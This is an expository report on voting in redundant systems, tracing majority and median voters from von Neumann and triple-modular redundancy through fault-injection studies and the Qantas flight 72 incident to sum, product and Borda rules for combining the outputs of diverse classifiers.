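# Voting on the outputs of diverse classifiers: masking failures or fusing evidence

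## Redundancy, voting and sensor fusion

A redundant system runs several units in parallel on the same job so that the whole system doesn't fail when one unit does. For example, an aircraft carries several sensors for the same quantity, and a chemical plant may run its safety program on three processors. Each unit is called a *channel*, whether it is a sensor, a program or a classifier (a program that sorts its input into one of a fixed set of classes, such as types of traffic sign). A *voter* is a function that combines the channels' outputs into one system output, though in some designs it can produce no output. Voters usually take a majority, a median or a sum.

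Suppose three thermometers in one tank read 80.1, 80.3 and 97.0 degrees. A plain average gives 85.8, which is probably more than five degrees off. A voter that drops the outlying reading and averages the two that agree gives 80.2. Engineers call this *failure masking*, which means combining the outputs so that a failed channel does not change the system's output.

*Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (2026) specifies nearly this rule for three sensor readings in an aircraft. If exactly one pair of readings differs by no more than a tolerance ε, the voter outputs the midpoint of that pair. If all three agree, or no two do, it outputs the mean of all three. When no two agree, the voter cannot tell which reading is faulty, so it falls back on the mean to give the controller a value.

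Channels can be identical or diverse. Identical channels protect against accidents that affect one unit at a time, such as a broken wire or a stray particle that flips a bit in memory. They don't protect against a design mistake, because every copy contains it and produces the same wrong output on the same input. To protect against design mistakes, engineers use *diversity*, a deliberate difference between channels (in design, training data or input) meant to make them fail on different cases. Diversity complicates the voter, though. Two copies of a program should agree to the last bit, so the voter only has to test for equality. Two sensors of different makes can differ slightly even when both are working properly, so somebody has to decide how large a difference counts as disagreement.

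### Where majority voting comes from

In January 1952 the mathematician John von Neumann gave five lectures at the California Institute of Technology, published in 1956, on how to build a dependable machine out of parts that each sometimes fail. The basic idea in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952) was to feed the same data to several identical machines and take the majority's result as true. He credited discussions in 1951 with the physicists Keith Brueckner and Murray Gell-Mann. On Web of Stories, Gell-Mann recalled an extreme version of the problem, in which units that work correctly with a probability only slightly above 50 percent are wired into many layers of majority votes. The hope was to prove that reliability would improve exponentially with the number of units.

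Ten years after the lectures, in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) worked out the scheme for computers in spacecraft and military equipment, where repair during operation was impractical. Three identical modules feed a voting circuit, which passes on the output that at least two of them share. The scheme is still called triple-modular redundancy, or "two out of three" for short.

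The reliability of the arrangement follows in a few lines. Let p be the probability that one channel gives the right output, and assume that the channels fail independently and that the voter never fails. The system is right in two cases:

- All three channels are right, which has probability p³.
- Exactly one channel is wrong. There are three ways to choose the wrong one, each with probability p²(1 − p), which makes 3p²(1 − p).

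The cases exclude each other, so the probabilities add:

R = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.95 this gives 2.7075 − 1.7148, or about 0.993. The chance of a wrong output drops about sevenfold, from 5 percent to about 0.7 percent, with three times the hardware. For p = 0.4 it gives 0.480 − 0.128 = 0.352, which is worse than a single channel. The gain over one channel, R − p, factors into p(1 − p)(2p − 1), so voting improves reliability when p is above one half and reduces it when p is below one half.

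Lyons and Vanderkulk concluded from that threshold that designers should triplicate a computer's modules separately rather than the whole machine. A machine whose failures arrive at a constant rate still works after time t with probability e^(−t/T), where T is its mean time to failure. On a mission of length T, a single computer survives with probability 0.37, while a system of three computers and a voter survives with probability 0.31. If designers instead divide the computer into 60 modules, each far more reliable than the whole, and triplicate each module with voting, the probability rises to 0.95.

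That figure still assumes perfect voters. If the voting circuitry of each module works with probability 0.999, the designer needs 67 modules instead of 60 to reach 0.95, and no amount of further cutting brings the system above about 0.988, because more modules also means more voters to fail. Von Neumann had allowed for this from the start. When the voter errs with probability ε and each channel with probability η, the output is wrong either because the voter faithfully passes on a wrong majority or because it spoils a right one, and the total is

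ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With ε = 0 this is the formula above, written for errors instead of successes. He showed that repeated voting can hold errors down only if ε is below one sixth, and even then the error level stays slightly above ε. For example, voters that err 8 percent of the time leave an error level of about 10 percent. *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (2026) still treats the classical majority voter as a possible single point of failure, and Lyons and Vanderkulk's design used three voting circuits instead of one.

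The other assumption, that channels fail independently, is much harder to satisfy when the channels are programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), majority voting over three AI-written programs cut the mean number of failures on a million inputs from 387 to 131. The formula for independent channels would have predicted fewer than one.

### Masking a failure and combining evidence

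Masking assumes that all healthy channels should give the same answer, within some tolerance. Three thermometers in the same tank should report the same temperature, so a reading 17 degrees away from the other two indicates a fault. Voting requires only a tolerance and some confidence that most channels are working at any given moment.

Sensor fusion assumes instead that each source holds partial and noisy evidence about something no single source measures well. The University of Bonn's *What is Sensor Data and Information Fusion?* describes it as combining incomplete, imperfect but complementary pieces of data to reach an understanding that one source could not provide, or not as accurately, reliably or cheaply. In this report, *sensor fusion* means combining sources using a model of what each one measures and how it errs, to get a better estimate than any of them gives alone.

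A car with a camera and a radar is the standard example of sensor fusion. IEEE's *Sensor fusion* notes that each type of sensor has failure modes that the others lack. Cameras do badly in low light and fog, while radar has limited angular resolution. In an invented example, the camera measures a cyclist's direction to within one degree but the distance only to within ten metres, while the radar measures the distance to within half a metre but the direction only to within five degrees. A majority vote between the two would be pointless. A fusion algorithm instead takes the distance mostly from the radar and the direction mostly from the camera, which gives a position that neither sensor could have supplied alone. The two sets of measurements will differ on every frame, even when both sensors are working properly. The algorithm weights each source according to how far it usually errs.

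Masking therefore treats a disagreement as grounds for excluding a channel, whereas fusion treats the same disagreement as ordinary noise and averages it away. A masking voter discards information when all channels are healthy. If a heavily weighted source breaks, a fusion rule carries the error straight into the estimate, because the rule's model of that source no longer holds.

The three thermometers can be used for either masking or fusion. If all three work and their small errors are independent, averaging them reduces the typical error by a factor of √3, about 1.7, which is a modest form of fusion. The flight-controller voter averages the readings when all three agree and switches to masking when one disagrees with the other two. When similar sensors report numbers, a designer can therefore get much of the benefit of both methods.

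### The question for classifiers

A classifier can output a label or a set of scores. A *label* is the single class that the classifier chooses, such as "7" or "stop sign". To choose it, the classifier usually computes a *score* for each class, which people often read as a probability, and picks the class with the highest score. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) used two types of neural network for reading handwritten digits. One type output ten bits, with a single 1 at the position of the chosen digit. If two digits tied for first place, the interface picked the one that came earlier in the list. The other type output a numerical weight for each of the ten digits, so a voter could also use the margin between the top digit and the others.

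Doran and Reif came to the subject from industrial safety engineering, and asked what happens when such networks are treated as sensors and standard redundancy techniques are applied to them. They argue that redundancy usually goes together with voting, which is a way of masking failures. When the sensors are diverse, with outputs that differ systematically but remain comparable, the voter is rarely more than an arithmetic or logical function. More complex functions generally belong to sensor fusion, which has a different objective. This leaves open, in their words, "how can the outputs of classifiers be voted on". They tried a logical voter and an additive one on pairs of digit readers and reported limited success.

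The middle step of that argument describes how engineers use the words more than it draws a hard boundary. Doran (2020), in *Voting Framework for Distributed Real-Time Ethernet based Dependable and Safe Systems*, observes that voting originally meant only masking errors, and that the term now also covers calculating an output value and reporting diagnostics. He wants to drop the field's unstated assumption that all the sensors under a voter are of one kind. His framework also allows weighted votes, with more weight for sensors close to what they measure. Such a weight already encodes a belief about how good each source is, which is how fusion begins. Even so, his prototype, which polled three laser distance sensors every 20 milliseconds, used a median within a two-out-of-three scheme.

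Much of the later work is called *N-version machine learning*. It runs several different models, or one model on several versions of the input, and combines the outputs at run time. The field is far from settled. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) takes the position that majority voting has inherent limitations and looks for more refined rules. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes metrics for how reliable such a system is.

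Classifiers are hard to fit into either approach. They resemble the thermometers in that every channel receives the same picture, which has one correct label, so a channel that gives a different label is wrong. But masking also requires a definition of a failed channel. A thermometer's data sheet provides one by stating a tolerance, and any reading outside it is a fault. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for "this image shows a pedestrian". If they could, they would program the rule directly instead of training a network. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aviation, rail and car industries, attributes the difficulty to the fact that a learned component gets its behaviour from data rather than from programmed instructions. It lists "specifiability" among the seven main obstacles to certifying such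 systems.

A network that reads a badly written 4 as a 9 is therefore doing what its training made it do, and will do so again, so it has not broken down in the ordinary sense. When Doran and Reif presented one image to a trained network 10,000 times, the output was the same each time. A second copy of the network would only check the hardware, which is why the interesting cases all involve diverse classifiers. The meaning of p in the two-out-of-three formula also changes, from the chance that a module subject to wear still works to an average over inputs, some of which are easy and some of which nearly every network gets wrong.

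With more than two classes, three voters can also fail to produce a majority. Lyons and Vanderkulk's modules put out single bits, so at least two of the three always matched. But three classifiers reading a digit can return a 4, a 7 and a 9. The voter then has no majority to pass on, and the labels, unlike the three stray sensor readings, cannot be averaged.

Most neural-network classifiers have no output for "don't know", which Doran and Reif regard as the fundamental problem. The network outputs one of its classes for any input, so every identification is either correct or false, and in functional safety a false identification is the dangerous kind of failure. A thermometer with a cut wire will often give a reading so far out of range that the controller can reject it without a vote. But if three classifiers trained to read digits receive a picture of the letter B, each will return a digit,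 and quite possibly all three will return 8.

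## Simple voters for signals and numbers, and why they are kept simple

Engineers developed the common voting rules for switches and sensors, and many of the voters people now try on classifiers are adaptations of those rules. They differ mainly in what counts as agreement and what the voter does when channels disagree.

### Voting on yes-or-no signals

The easiest signal to vote on has two values, such as the output of a switch that closes when a tank gets too hot. A *k-out-of-n* voter outputs "yes" when at least k of its n inputs are "yes". If three such switches control the emergency shutdown of a plant, k determines which failures the plant can tolerate. With k = 1, one switch that closes by mistake shuts the plant down, while with k = 3, one switch that sticks open prevents a necessary shutdown. With k = 2, the plant can tolerate one failure of either kind. In general, the voter tolerates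 up to k − 1 false alarms and up to n − k switches stuck open. These limits add up to n − 1, so with a fixed number of switches, more protection against one kind of failure means less against the other.

Two out of three is also a majority vote, and an odd number of two-valued inputs always has a majority. Longer outputs don't always have one. Parhami's *New Designs for Voting Networks Based on the Boyer-Moore Majority-Finding Algorithm* gives an example of how voting on binary numbers one digit at a time can go wrong. Five channels put out 110, 000, 110, 101 and 001. No value occurs three times, yet the digit-by-digit majority is 100, which none of the channels put out. A voter for longer outputs therefore has to compare whole values.

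### Voting on numbers

Suppose three thermometers in one tank read 20.1, 20.3 and 35.0 degrees. An *exact majority* voter outputs the value that more than half of the channels share. No two of these readings are equal, so the voter outputs nothing, even though two of the thermometers are probably fine. Exact voting suits identical copies of a program but not sensors. It also fails for diverse programs that calculate with decimals, because rounding alone makes their results differ slightly.

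A *majority within a tolerance* solves this problem. Two readings agree if they differ by no more than a fixed amount, here 0.5 degrees, and the voter produces an output if more than half of the channels agree. The readings 20.1 and 20.3 agree, so the voter can output either of them or their average, 20.2.

A *plurality* voter takes the largest agreeing group, even if it is smaller than half. With three channels this makes no difference, because any agreeing pair is a majority. With five readings of 20.1, 20.3, 27, 31 and 35, a plurality voter returns 20.2, while a majority voter needs three readings that agree and only two do.

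The *median* voter outputs the middle value, 20.3. The *mean* is 25.1, almost five degrees above the two thermometers that agree.

If the readings are 20.1, 27 and 35 instead, no two are within 0.5 degrees of each other. The majority and plurality voters output nothing, while the median voter returns 27 and the mean voter returns 27.4. *A Novel Family of Weighted Average Voters for Fault-Tolerant Computer Control Systems* (Latif-Shabgahi, Hirst and Bennett, 2003) describes this difference as the main division among voters. An *agreement-based* voter returns an output only if enough channels agree, and otherwise its result is *undecided*. An *always-answering* voter returns an output however much the channels disagree. It either selects one input, as the median does, or blends them, as the mean does.

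| Voter | 20.1, 20.3, 35.0 | 20.1, 27, 35 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact majority | undecided | undecided | agreement-based |
| Majority within 0.5 | 20.2 | undecided | agreement-based |
| Plurality within 0.5 | 20.2 | undecided | agreement-based |
| Median | 20.3 | 27.0 | always-answering |
| Mean | 25.1 | 27.4 | always-answering |
| Weighted average, q = 1 | 20.8 | 27.1 | always-answering |
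| Weighted average, q = 4 | 20.2 | 26.2 | always-answering |

An undecided result is useful only if the system can do something safe without an answer, such as shutting down a chemical plant or stopping a train. An aircraft can't stop in flight, and its control program needs a number in every cycle, so for redundant sensors designers often use voters that always produce an output.

### Weighting each reading by its agreement

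The last two rows of the table use the rule that Latif-Shabgahi, Hirst and Bennett proposed, which lies between a mean and a majority vote. It has three steps:

1. For each pair of readings, take the distance d between them and compute their agreement, s = 1/(1 + (d/a)^q).
2. Give each reading a weight equal to its average agreement with the other readings.
3. Multiply each reading by its weight, add the products, and divide by the sum of the weights.

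The agreement s is 1 for identical readings, one half for readings at distance a, and close to 0 for readings far apart. The parameter a therefore acts as a tolerance, and q sets how sharply agreement falls around that distance.

With a = 0.5 and q = 1, the readings 20.1 and 20.3 have an agreement of 0.71, and each has an agreement of about 0.03 with the reading of 35.0. The weights are 0.37, 0.37 and 0.03, and the output is 20.8, so the outlier still raises the output by 0.6 degrees. Increasing q to 2 lowers the output to 20.22, and increasing it to 4 lowers it to 20.20.

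A larger q moves the rule towards a majority vote because it raises the ratio d/a to a higher power. If two readings are closer than a, the ratio is below 1, so its power approaches 0 as q grows, and s approaches 1. If they are further apart than a, the power grows without limit and s approaches 0. The graded measure turns into a yes-or-no test with the threshold a, and in the example only the agreeing pair keeps any weight.

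Unlike a majority vote, this voter returns a value even when no readings agree. For the readings 20.1, 27 and 35 with q = 4, all three weights are below 0.0001, but the last step divides by their sum, which scales them back up, and the voter returns 26.2. As q increases, the output approaches 23.55, the midpoint of the two closest readings. A designer who wants the voter to withhold an answer in such cases has to add a separate test, for example on the size of the weights.

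### What fault-injection tests found

Researchers compare voters by simulating a system whose right answer they know, adding errors to the channels and counting the results. Bass, Latif-Shabgahi and Bennett (1997) tested seven voters on a simulated three-channel system with errors in several channels at once. Using several errors matters because the majority, plurality and median voters give nearly the same output when only one channel is faulty, as they did for the readings 20.1, 20.3 and 35.0.

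A catastrophic error here is an *accepted error*, a wrong answer that the voter passes on as correct. The majority and plurality voters produced the fewest of these errors. The median voter produced the most, but it also produced the most correct results. Another design, the three-domain voter, fell in between.

The median voter can be both the most often right and the most often dangerously wrong because it always gives an answer. If any two of three readings agree within the tolerance, the middle reading by size belongs to an agreeing pair, so the median is close to the majority voter's output. The two voters differ substantially only when no two readings agree. The majority voter then gives no answer, while the median voter in effect guesses, which produces both its extra correct results and its extra accepted errors. For example, if the true temperature is 20 degrees, the readings 13,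 20.1 and 27 give a correct median, while 20.1, 27 and 35 give a wrong one.

In *Smoothing voter*, Latif-Shabgahi, Bennett and Bass (2003) describe a voter designed to keep more of the correct results. It takes a majority when there is one and falls back on its own earlier outputs when no two channels agree. This makes sense for a quantity such as temperature, which changes little from one reading to the next. In error-injection tests, it gave more correct results than the majority voter and was safer than the median voter. Latif-Shabgahi et al. recommend it where a slight loss of safety is tolerable.

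The 2003 test of the weighted averages used a signal that varied between 0 and 80. The experimenters added random errors to all three channels, ran 10,000 votes, and counted an output as correct if it was within 0.5 of the true value. With short-lived errors, the version with q = 1 did best, giving up to 1 percent more correct outputs than an older distance-weighted voter by Lorczak, and raising q lowered the number of correct outputs at every error size. With small permanent errors, the new voters' advantage over Lorczak's was 1 to 12 percent.

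That last result is probably partly due to the kind of error. The permitted range of the random errors was symmetric around the true value, so errors in different channels tended to cancel, which favours voters that average more. When a single sensor is broken, no other error cancels its error. In the thermometer example, which has that kind of fault, q = 1 gave the worst of the weighted averages. Latif-Shabgahi and colleagues also call the agreement measure for q = 1 problematic, because it assigns some agreement even to readings that are very far apart.

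More channels don't necessarily give more correct answers either. *Voting with Dynamic Threshold Values for Real-Time Fault Tolerant Control Systems* (Latif-Shabgahi, Tokhi and Taghvaei, 2005) compared majority voters with three and five inputs, again with errors in every channel. The five-input voters gave fewer wrong outputs but also fewer correct ones, because they needed three channels to agree instead of two and so withheld an output more often.

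### The reasons for keeping voters simple

*A taxonomy for software voting algorithms used in safety-critical systems* (Latif-Shabgahi, Bass and Bennett, 2004) classifies many more voters than these, drawing on more than 70 references. Safety engineers still often use a majority or a median, for four main reasons.

The voter is often the only part of the system without a spare. Parhami notes that failures in voting hardware tend to be critical, and that in most designs the circuits grow faster than the number of inputs. Triplicating the voter, as Lyons and Vanderkulk did, protects against a broken circuit but not against a mistake in the voter's design. The fault-injection experiments of 2003 and 2005 relied on the assumption that the voter always works, on the grounds that a voting algorithm is usually simpler than the programs it monitors. That assumption is reasonable for a median, but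 it gets weaker with every feature a designer adds.

A simple voter is also easier to verify. A two-out-of-three voter for yes-or-no signals has eight possible combinations of inputs, and an engineer can test all of them. A median of three numbers has six possible orderings to check, ignoring ties. Neither voter has memory, so earlier inputs don't affect its output. When a voter depends on its past outputs, as the smoothing voter does, engineers have to consider sequences of inputs, and the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with their length.

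Speed is a related argument for simple voters, but it seems weaker, because a weighted average of three readings takes only a few dozen arithmetic operations. Speed matters more for voting circuits with dozens of inputs, which researchers are considering for very small and unreliable electronic components. Even there, Parhami proposes avoiding the delay by passing on a probable majority value at once, checking in parallel whether it is the majority, and rerunning the computation in the rare case that it isn't.

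The third reason is that simple voters need almost no knowledge of how the channels err. A median needs none, and a majority vote needs only a tolerance. Inverse-variance weighting, a standard method of sensor fusion, requires an estimate of each sensor's typical error, which can be wrong or out of date. But without such estimates, a simple voter ignores real differences in quality, such as the difference between an excellent thermometer and a mediocre one.

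A good simple voter, such as the median, limits how much one faulty channel can affect the output. If two of three thermometers are working, the median stays within the range of their readings, whatever the third one shows. If both working thermometers read below 35, a third reading of 35 gives the same median as a reading of 35,000. With a mean, one channel can move the output by any amount.

Kosheleva and Kreinovich, in *Voting Aggregation Leads to (Interval) Median*, start from the natural-sounding requirement that if most of the estimates have some property, the combined estimate should have it too. No rule can satisfy this for every property, but requiring it only for upper and lower bounds leads to the median. With three readings, for example, two are always less than or equal to the middle one, so the output must be too. Two are also always greater than or equal to the middle one,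 so the output must equal it.

The weighted average doesn't always limit an outlier's influence as firmly. With q = 1 and two thermometers at 20.1 and 20.3, the third reading's pull on the output levels off at about 0.7 degrees as that reading moves further away, because its weight falls in inverse proportion to its distance. With q = 2 or more, the pull fades to zero.

All of these guarantees assume that most channels are healthy. If three sensors read 20.1, 27 and 35, the voter outputs the median, 27, and the system that receives it cannot detect that no two sensors agreed. Hadzieva and Simevski (2015), in *Theoretical Aspects of a Design Method for Programmable NMR Voters*, observe that elaborate systems need voters that give additional information, such as how many channels agree. Reporting this count alongside the median adds little complexity and makes the output much more informative,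 so the argument for simplicity does not justify leaving it out.

### Tolerances and thresholds

A majority vote on sensor readings depends on its tolerance, which the designer can calculate in an ideal case. If every working thermometer is accurate to within 0.25 degrees, two working ones never differ by more than 0.5. Parhami (2007), in *Distributed Interval Voting with Node Failures of Various Types*, treats such readings as intervals that are guaranteed to contain the true value. The readings 20.1 and 20.3 become the intervals from 19.85 to 20.35 and from 20.05 to 20.55, which overlap between 20.05 and 20.35. If both thermometers are working, the true temperature is in the overlap. The overlap is narrower than either interval, so the vote also improves precision.

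Such guarantees are often missing in practice. According to Latif-Shabgahi and colleagues, there is no analytical way to set the tolerance, and most designers rely on rules of thumb and their knowledge of the application. The voter rejects healthy channels if the tolerance is too small and counts faulty readings as agreement if it is too large. In one of their examples, the correct value is 12 and the channels report 12, 12.9 and 13.8. A voter with a tolerance of 0.6 gives no output, while one with a tolerance of about 2.9 returns 12.9.

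They proposed a tolerance that changes with the system's operating mode and the size of the readings. They simulated a signal ranging from 50 to 150 and compared a fixed tolerance of 0.5 with a tolerance of 1 percent of the signal. For errors of up to 1, the adjustable voter scored about 27 percent higher on correct outputs and 23 percent higher on safety. At least part of this improvement must come from more lenient marking, because the experiment also used each voter's tolerance to decide whether its output was correct. The fixed voter's output had to be within 0.5 of the true value, while the adjustable voter's could be off by as much as 1.5 at the signal's peak. During the half of each cycle when the signal was above 100, errors of up to 1 could not make the adjustable voter's output count as wrong.

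Agreement within a tolerance is also not transitive. In Parhami's example, the values are 2.010, 2.020 and 2.022, and the tolerance is 0.01. The first value agrees with the second and the second with the third, but the first does not agree with the third. The designer has to decide whether these values form one group of three or two overlapping pairs, and the output can depend on that decision.

*The Consistent Comparison Problem in N-Version Software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) identified a problem in diverse programs that no tolerance on the outputs solves. Suppose three programs calculate a temperature and open a valve fully if it is above 30 degrees. The true temperature is almost exactly 30. One program gets 29.9999 and keeps the valve closed, while the other two get 30.0001 and open it. All three are correct within the precision of their arithmetic, but their outputs are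 as far apart as they can be, so a voter would treat the first program as faulty. If the programs make several such comparisons in sequence, they can even produce three different outputs, and the voter finds no majority although none of them has failed.

Rounding the temperatures before the comparison does not help, because two close temperatures can still fall on either side of a rounding boundary and become different numbers. Brilliant and colleagues showed that it is impossible to guarantee that programs will be consistent when they compare the results of finite-precision calculations. A classifier makes the same kind of comparison when it turns scores into a label, so two good classifiers can differ on an image near the boundary between two classes.

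### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched down while cruising at 37,000 feet. The dive injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, many of whom hit the ceiling. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, one of three redundant data units had been sending brief false values, and the flight control computers acted on one of those values.

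For most quantities, the computers used the median of the three units. They made an exception for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. One of its three sensors was on the left side of the fuselage, and the other two were close together on the right. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, the two sensors on the right could be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one on the left. The designers therefore used a different rule:

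1. The computer normally took the average of the left sensor and one of the right sensors, and limited how fast this value could change.
2. If either of those sensors strayed too far from the median of all three, the computer ignored the current readings and held the last valid value for 1.2 seconds.
3. At the end of the 1.2 seconds it accepted the current average once, without the comparison with the median and without the limit on rapid changes. It then returned to the first step.

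A separate check excluded a unit for the rest of the flight if its value strayed for more than one second. The rule handled single spikes, steady drifts and sudden permanent jumps. But on this flight the faulty unit sent one short spike, which started the 1.2-second hold, and another that was present when the hold ended. Neither lasted long enough for the computer to exclude the unit. In Airbus's reconstruction, the computer averaged a false value of 50.6 degrees with a correct one of 2.3 degrees and got about 26 degrees. This average indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling, so the computer pushed the nose down.

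A plain median would have ignored both spikes, since the other two units were working normally, so the accident supports the case for simple voters without memory. But the designers had a good reason to avoid the median. It protects against one bad channel, and here two channels could go wrong for a shared reason. In December 1991, during a test flight of the closely related A340, the two sensors on the right were temporarily wrong together, and an earlier version of the algorithm rejected the correct sensor on the left. Airbus added the 1.2-second hold in response.

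Airbus's safety assessment had concluded that the new algorithm could handle spikes and drifts from a single unit, but it did not identify the case of two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The algorithm's behaviour depended on the timing of its inputs, and ATSB notes that simulation and testing cannot cover every pattern of inputs to such a complex system. The same aircraft had experienced the fault in 2006, with spikes over 30 minutes and no reported effect on its flight path. The 2008 flight was the only known case in which the weakness caused a dive in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm, and ATSB says that incorrect data from any one of the three units no longer affects it.

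## Combining class labels and class scores

The median, the mean and the tolerance all rely on readings having an order and a distance between them. A temperature of 20.2 degrees lies between 20.1 and 20.3, but nothing lies between the classes "stop" and "give way". A voter could take the median of the class numbers, but programmers assign those numbers arbitrarily. In a widely used collection of German traffic signs, class 13 is "give way", class 14 is "stop" and class 15 closes a road to traffic in both directions. If one network outputs 13 and another outputs 15, the average is 14, which means "stop", although neither network chose that class.

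A tolerance is just as meaningless. For a digit reader, 4 is no closer to 5 than to 9, and in bad handwriting it is easier to confuse with 9. Speed limits are a partial exception, because 50 is the middle value of 30, 50 and 120, but a sign reader also has to recognise signs that aren't on that scale. A voter that receives only labels can therefore do little more than check whether they match.

Labels also omit how close each decision was. In *Using a Classifier Ensemble for Proactive Quality Monitoring and Control*, Thomas, Bril El Haouzi and colleagues (2018) wanted to predict defects in lacquered furniture. They point out that a threshold of 0.5 puts scores of 0.49 and 0.51 in different classes, although the scores are almost the same. Suppose three classifiers give "defect" scores of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.02. Two of the three labels are "defect", so a majority vote reports a defect. The average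 score is 0.35, so averaging before applying the threshold gives "no defect".

### Rules for labels and rankings

A *majority* vote on class labels outputs a class only if more than half of the channels choose it, while a *plurality* vote outputs the class with the most votes. *Safety-Aware Weighted Voting for N-version Traffic Sign Recognition System* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2024) illustrates the difference with five networks. If the labels are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, a majority vote is undecided and a plurality vote outputs 1. If the labels are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, the plurality vote is tied.

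A *weighted vote* gives each channel a fixed weight, adds up the weights of the channels that chose each class, and outputs the class with the largest total. The weights usually reflect how well each channel did in earlier tests.

Some classifiers can rank all the classes from most to least likely, and the *Borda count* combines these rankings. It gives a class one point for every class ranked below it and adds up the points from all the classifiers. With three classes, first place is worth two points, second place one and last place none. A class that comes second in every ranking can therefore beat a class that some classifiers put first and others put last.

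### Rules for scores

Class scores are numbers, so unlike class labels, they can be combined arithmetically. A score rule combines the classifiers' scores for each class into one number and outputs the class with the highest result. The *sum rule* adds the scores, which picks the same class as averaging them. The *product rule* multiplies them. The *maximum*, *minimum* and *median* rules take the largest, smallest and middle score for each class.

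The rules can disagree completely. In the following invented example, two classifiers slightly prefer A to B and a third prefers C.

| | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | |
| Classifier 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | |
| Classifier 3 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.60 | |
| Votes | 2 | 0 | 1 | A |
| Borda points | 4 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | A |
| Sum | 1.02 | 1.28 | 0.70 | B |
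| Product | 0.0050 | 0.0770 | 0.0015 | B |
| Minimum | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.05 | B |
| Maximum | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 | C |

The sum rule outputs B, which none of the classifiers ranked first. If the scores are good estimates of probability, B is a sensible answer, because all three classifiers give it a fairly high score, while the third gives A a very low score and the other two give C a very low score. The majority vote doesn't use this information because it counts only first choices. The maximum rule doesn't use it either, because it compares only the highest score for each class. From the point of view of failure masking, however, B looks like a malfunction, much like the number that Parhami's digit-by-digit majority produced, which none of the channels had output.

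### Where the product and sum rules come from

Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998), in *On Combining Classifiers*, showed that the common rules all follow from probability theory if one makes enough assumptions. They considered R classifiers that each make their own measurements of the same object, such as a camera image of a face and a recording of a voice. Call the measurements x₁ to x_R. The best a voter can do is to choose the class c with the highest probability given all the measurements together, P(c | x₁, …, x_R). Nobody can normally calculate that directly, because it requires knowing how all the measurements vary jointly. What the classifiers supply are the separate probabilities P(c | x₁), P(c | x₂) and so on. The derivation of the product rule gets from the separate ones to the joint one in three steps:

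1. By Bayes' theorem, P(c | x₁, …, x_R) is proportional to P(c) · p(x₁, …, x_R | c). Here P(c) is the *prior*, the probability of the class before anyone has measured anything.
2. Assume *conditional independence*: among objects of the same class, one classifier's measurements carry no information about another's. The joint term then splits into the product p(x₁ | c) · … · p(x_R | c).
3. Apply Bayes' theorem again to each factor. Each p(xᵢ | c) is proportional to P(c | xᵢ) / P(c).

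Putting these together gives, up to a constant that is the same for every class,

P(c)^(1−R) · P(c | x₁) · … · P(c | x_R).

If all classes are equally common, the first factor makes no difference and the voter simply multiplies the scores.

The sum rule needs a further assumption, that no classifier's score moves far from the prior. Write each score as P(c | xᵢ) = P(c) · (1 + δᵢ), where δᵢ is small. The expression above becomes

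P(c) · (1 + δ₁) · … · (1 + δ_R).

Multiplying out the brackets gives 1, plus the sum of the δᵢ, plus products of two or more of them. If every δᵢ is small, those products are tiny and can be dropped. What remains is P(c) · (1 + δ₁ + … + δ_R), which is the same as

(1 − R) · P(c) + P(c | x₁) + … + P(c | x_R).

With equal priors, the voter just adds the scores.

For example, take two equally common classes and three classifiers that give one of them 0.52, 0.53 and 0.51, so that the values of δ are 0.04, 0.06 and 0.02. The exact product of the brackets is 1.124, and the approximation is close at 1.12. If all three classifiers give 0.9, each δ is 0.8, the exact value is 5.83 and the approximation is 3.4. For the other class, the exact value is 0.008 and the approximation is −1.4, which can't be a probability. Kittler and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic in most applications,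 since a classifier whose scores barely differ from the priors has learned very little.

The remaining rules approximate the product and sum rules. A product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never larger than the smallest of them, so the minimum can stand in for the product. An average is never larger than the largest number, so the maximum can stand in for the sum. The median replaces the average when a designer worries about outliers. Rounding every classifier's highest score up to 1 and its other scores down to 0 turns the sum rule into a count of votes.

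With two classes and two classifiers, the product and sum rules pick the same class, as Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel (2001) proved in *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules*. Suppose the classifiers give class A the scores a and b, and class B the scores 1 − a and 1 − b. The product rule picks A if ab > (1 − a)(1 − b). The right side expands to 1 − a − b + ab, so the condition simplifies to a + b > 1, which is also the condition for the sum rule to pick A.

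The derivation doesn't apply to the usual N-version system, where several networks receive the same picture. Those networks all estimate the same probability from the same evidence, so they are far from independent. In the extreme case, the system consists of three copies of one network that gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The copies contain no more information than a single network, so the probability of A should stay at 0.9. Averaging keeps it there, but the product rule raises it to 0.999 after the results are rescaled to add up to 1. For networks that share their input, the sum rule therefore has a simpler justification than Kittler's. Averaging cancels some of the networks' errors if those errors differ, as it does with the readings of three thermometers.

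### Why the cruder rule often wins

A second invented example shows the main weakness of the product rule. Two classifiers give A 0.90, B 0.10 and C 0. A third gives A 0.001, B 0.5 and C 0.499. The sums are 1.801 for A, 0.700 for B and 0.499 for C, so the sum rule picks A, as do the majority, the median and the maximum. The products are 0.00081 for A, 0.005 for B and 0 for C, so the product rule picks B. One near-zero score has overruled two classifiers that were 90 percent sure. (The Borda count ends in a tie, with four points each for A and B.)

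This veto would be correct if the third classifier had evidence that the object is almost certainly not an A. But few classifiers can distinguish a probability of 0.001 from one of 0.007. If the third classifier's score for A had been 0.007, A would have won under the product rule too.

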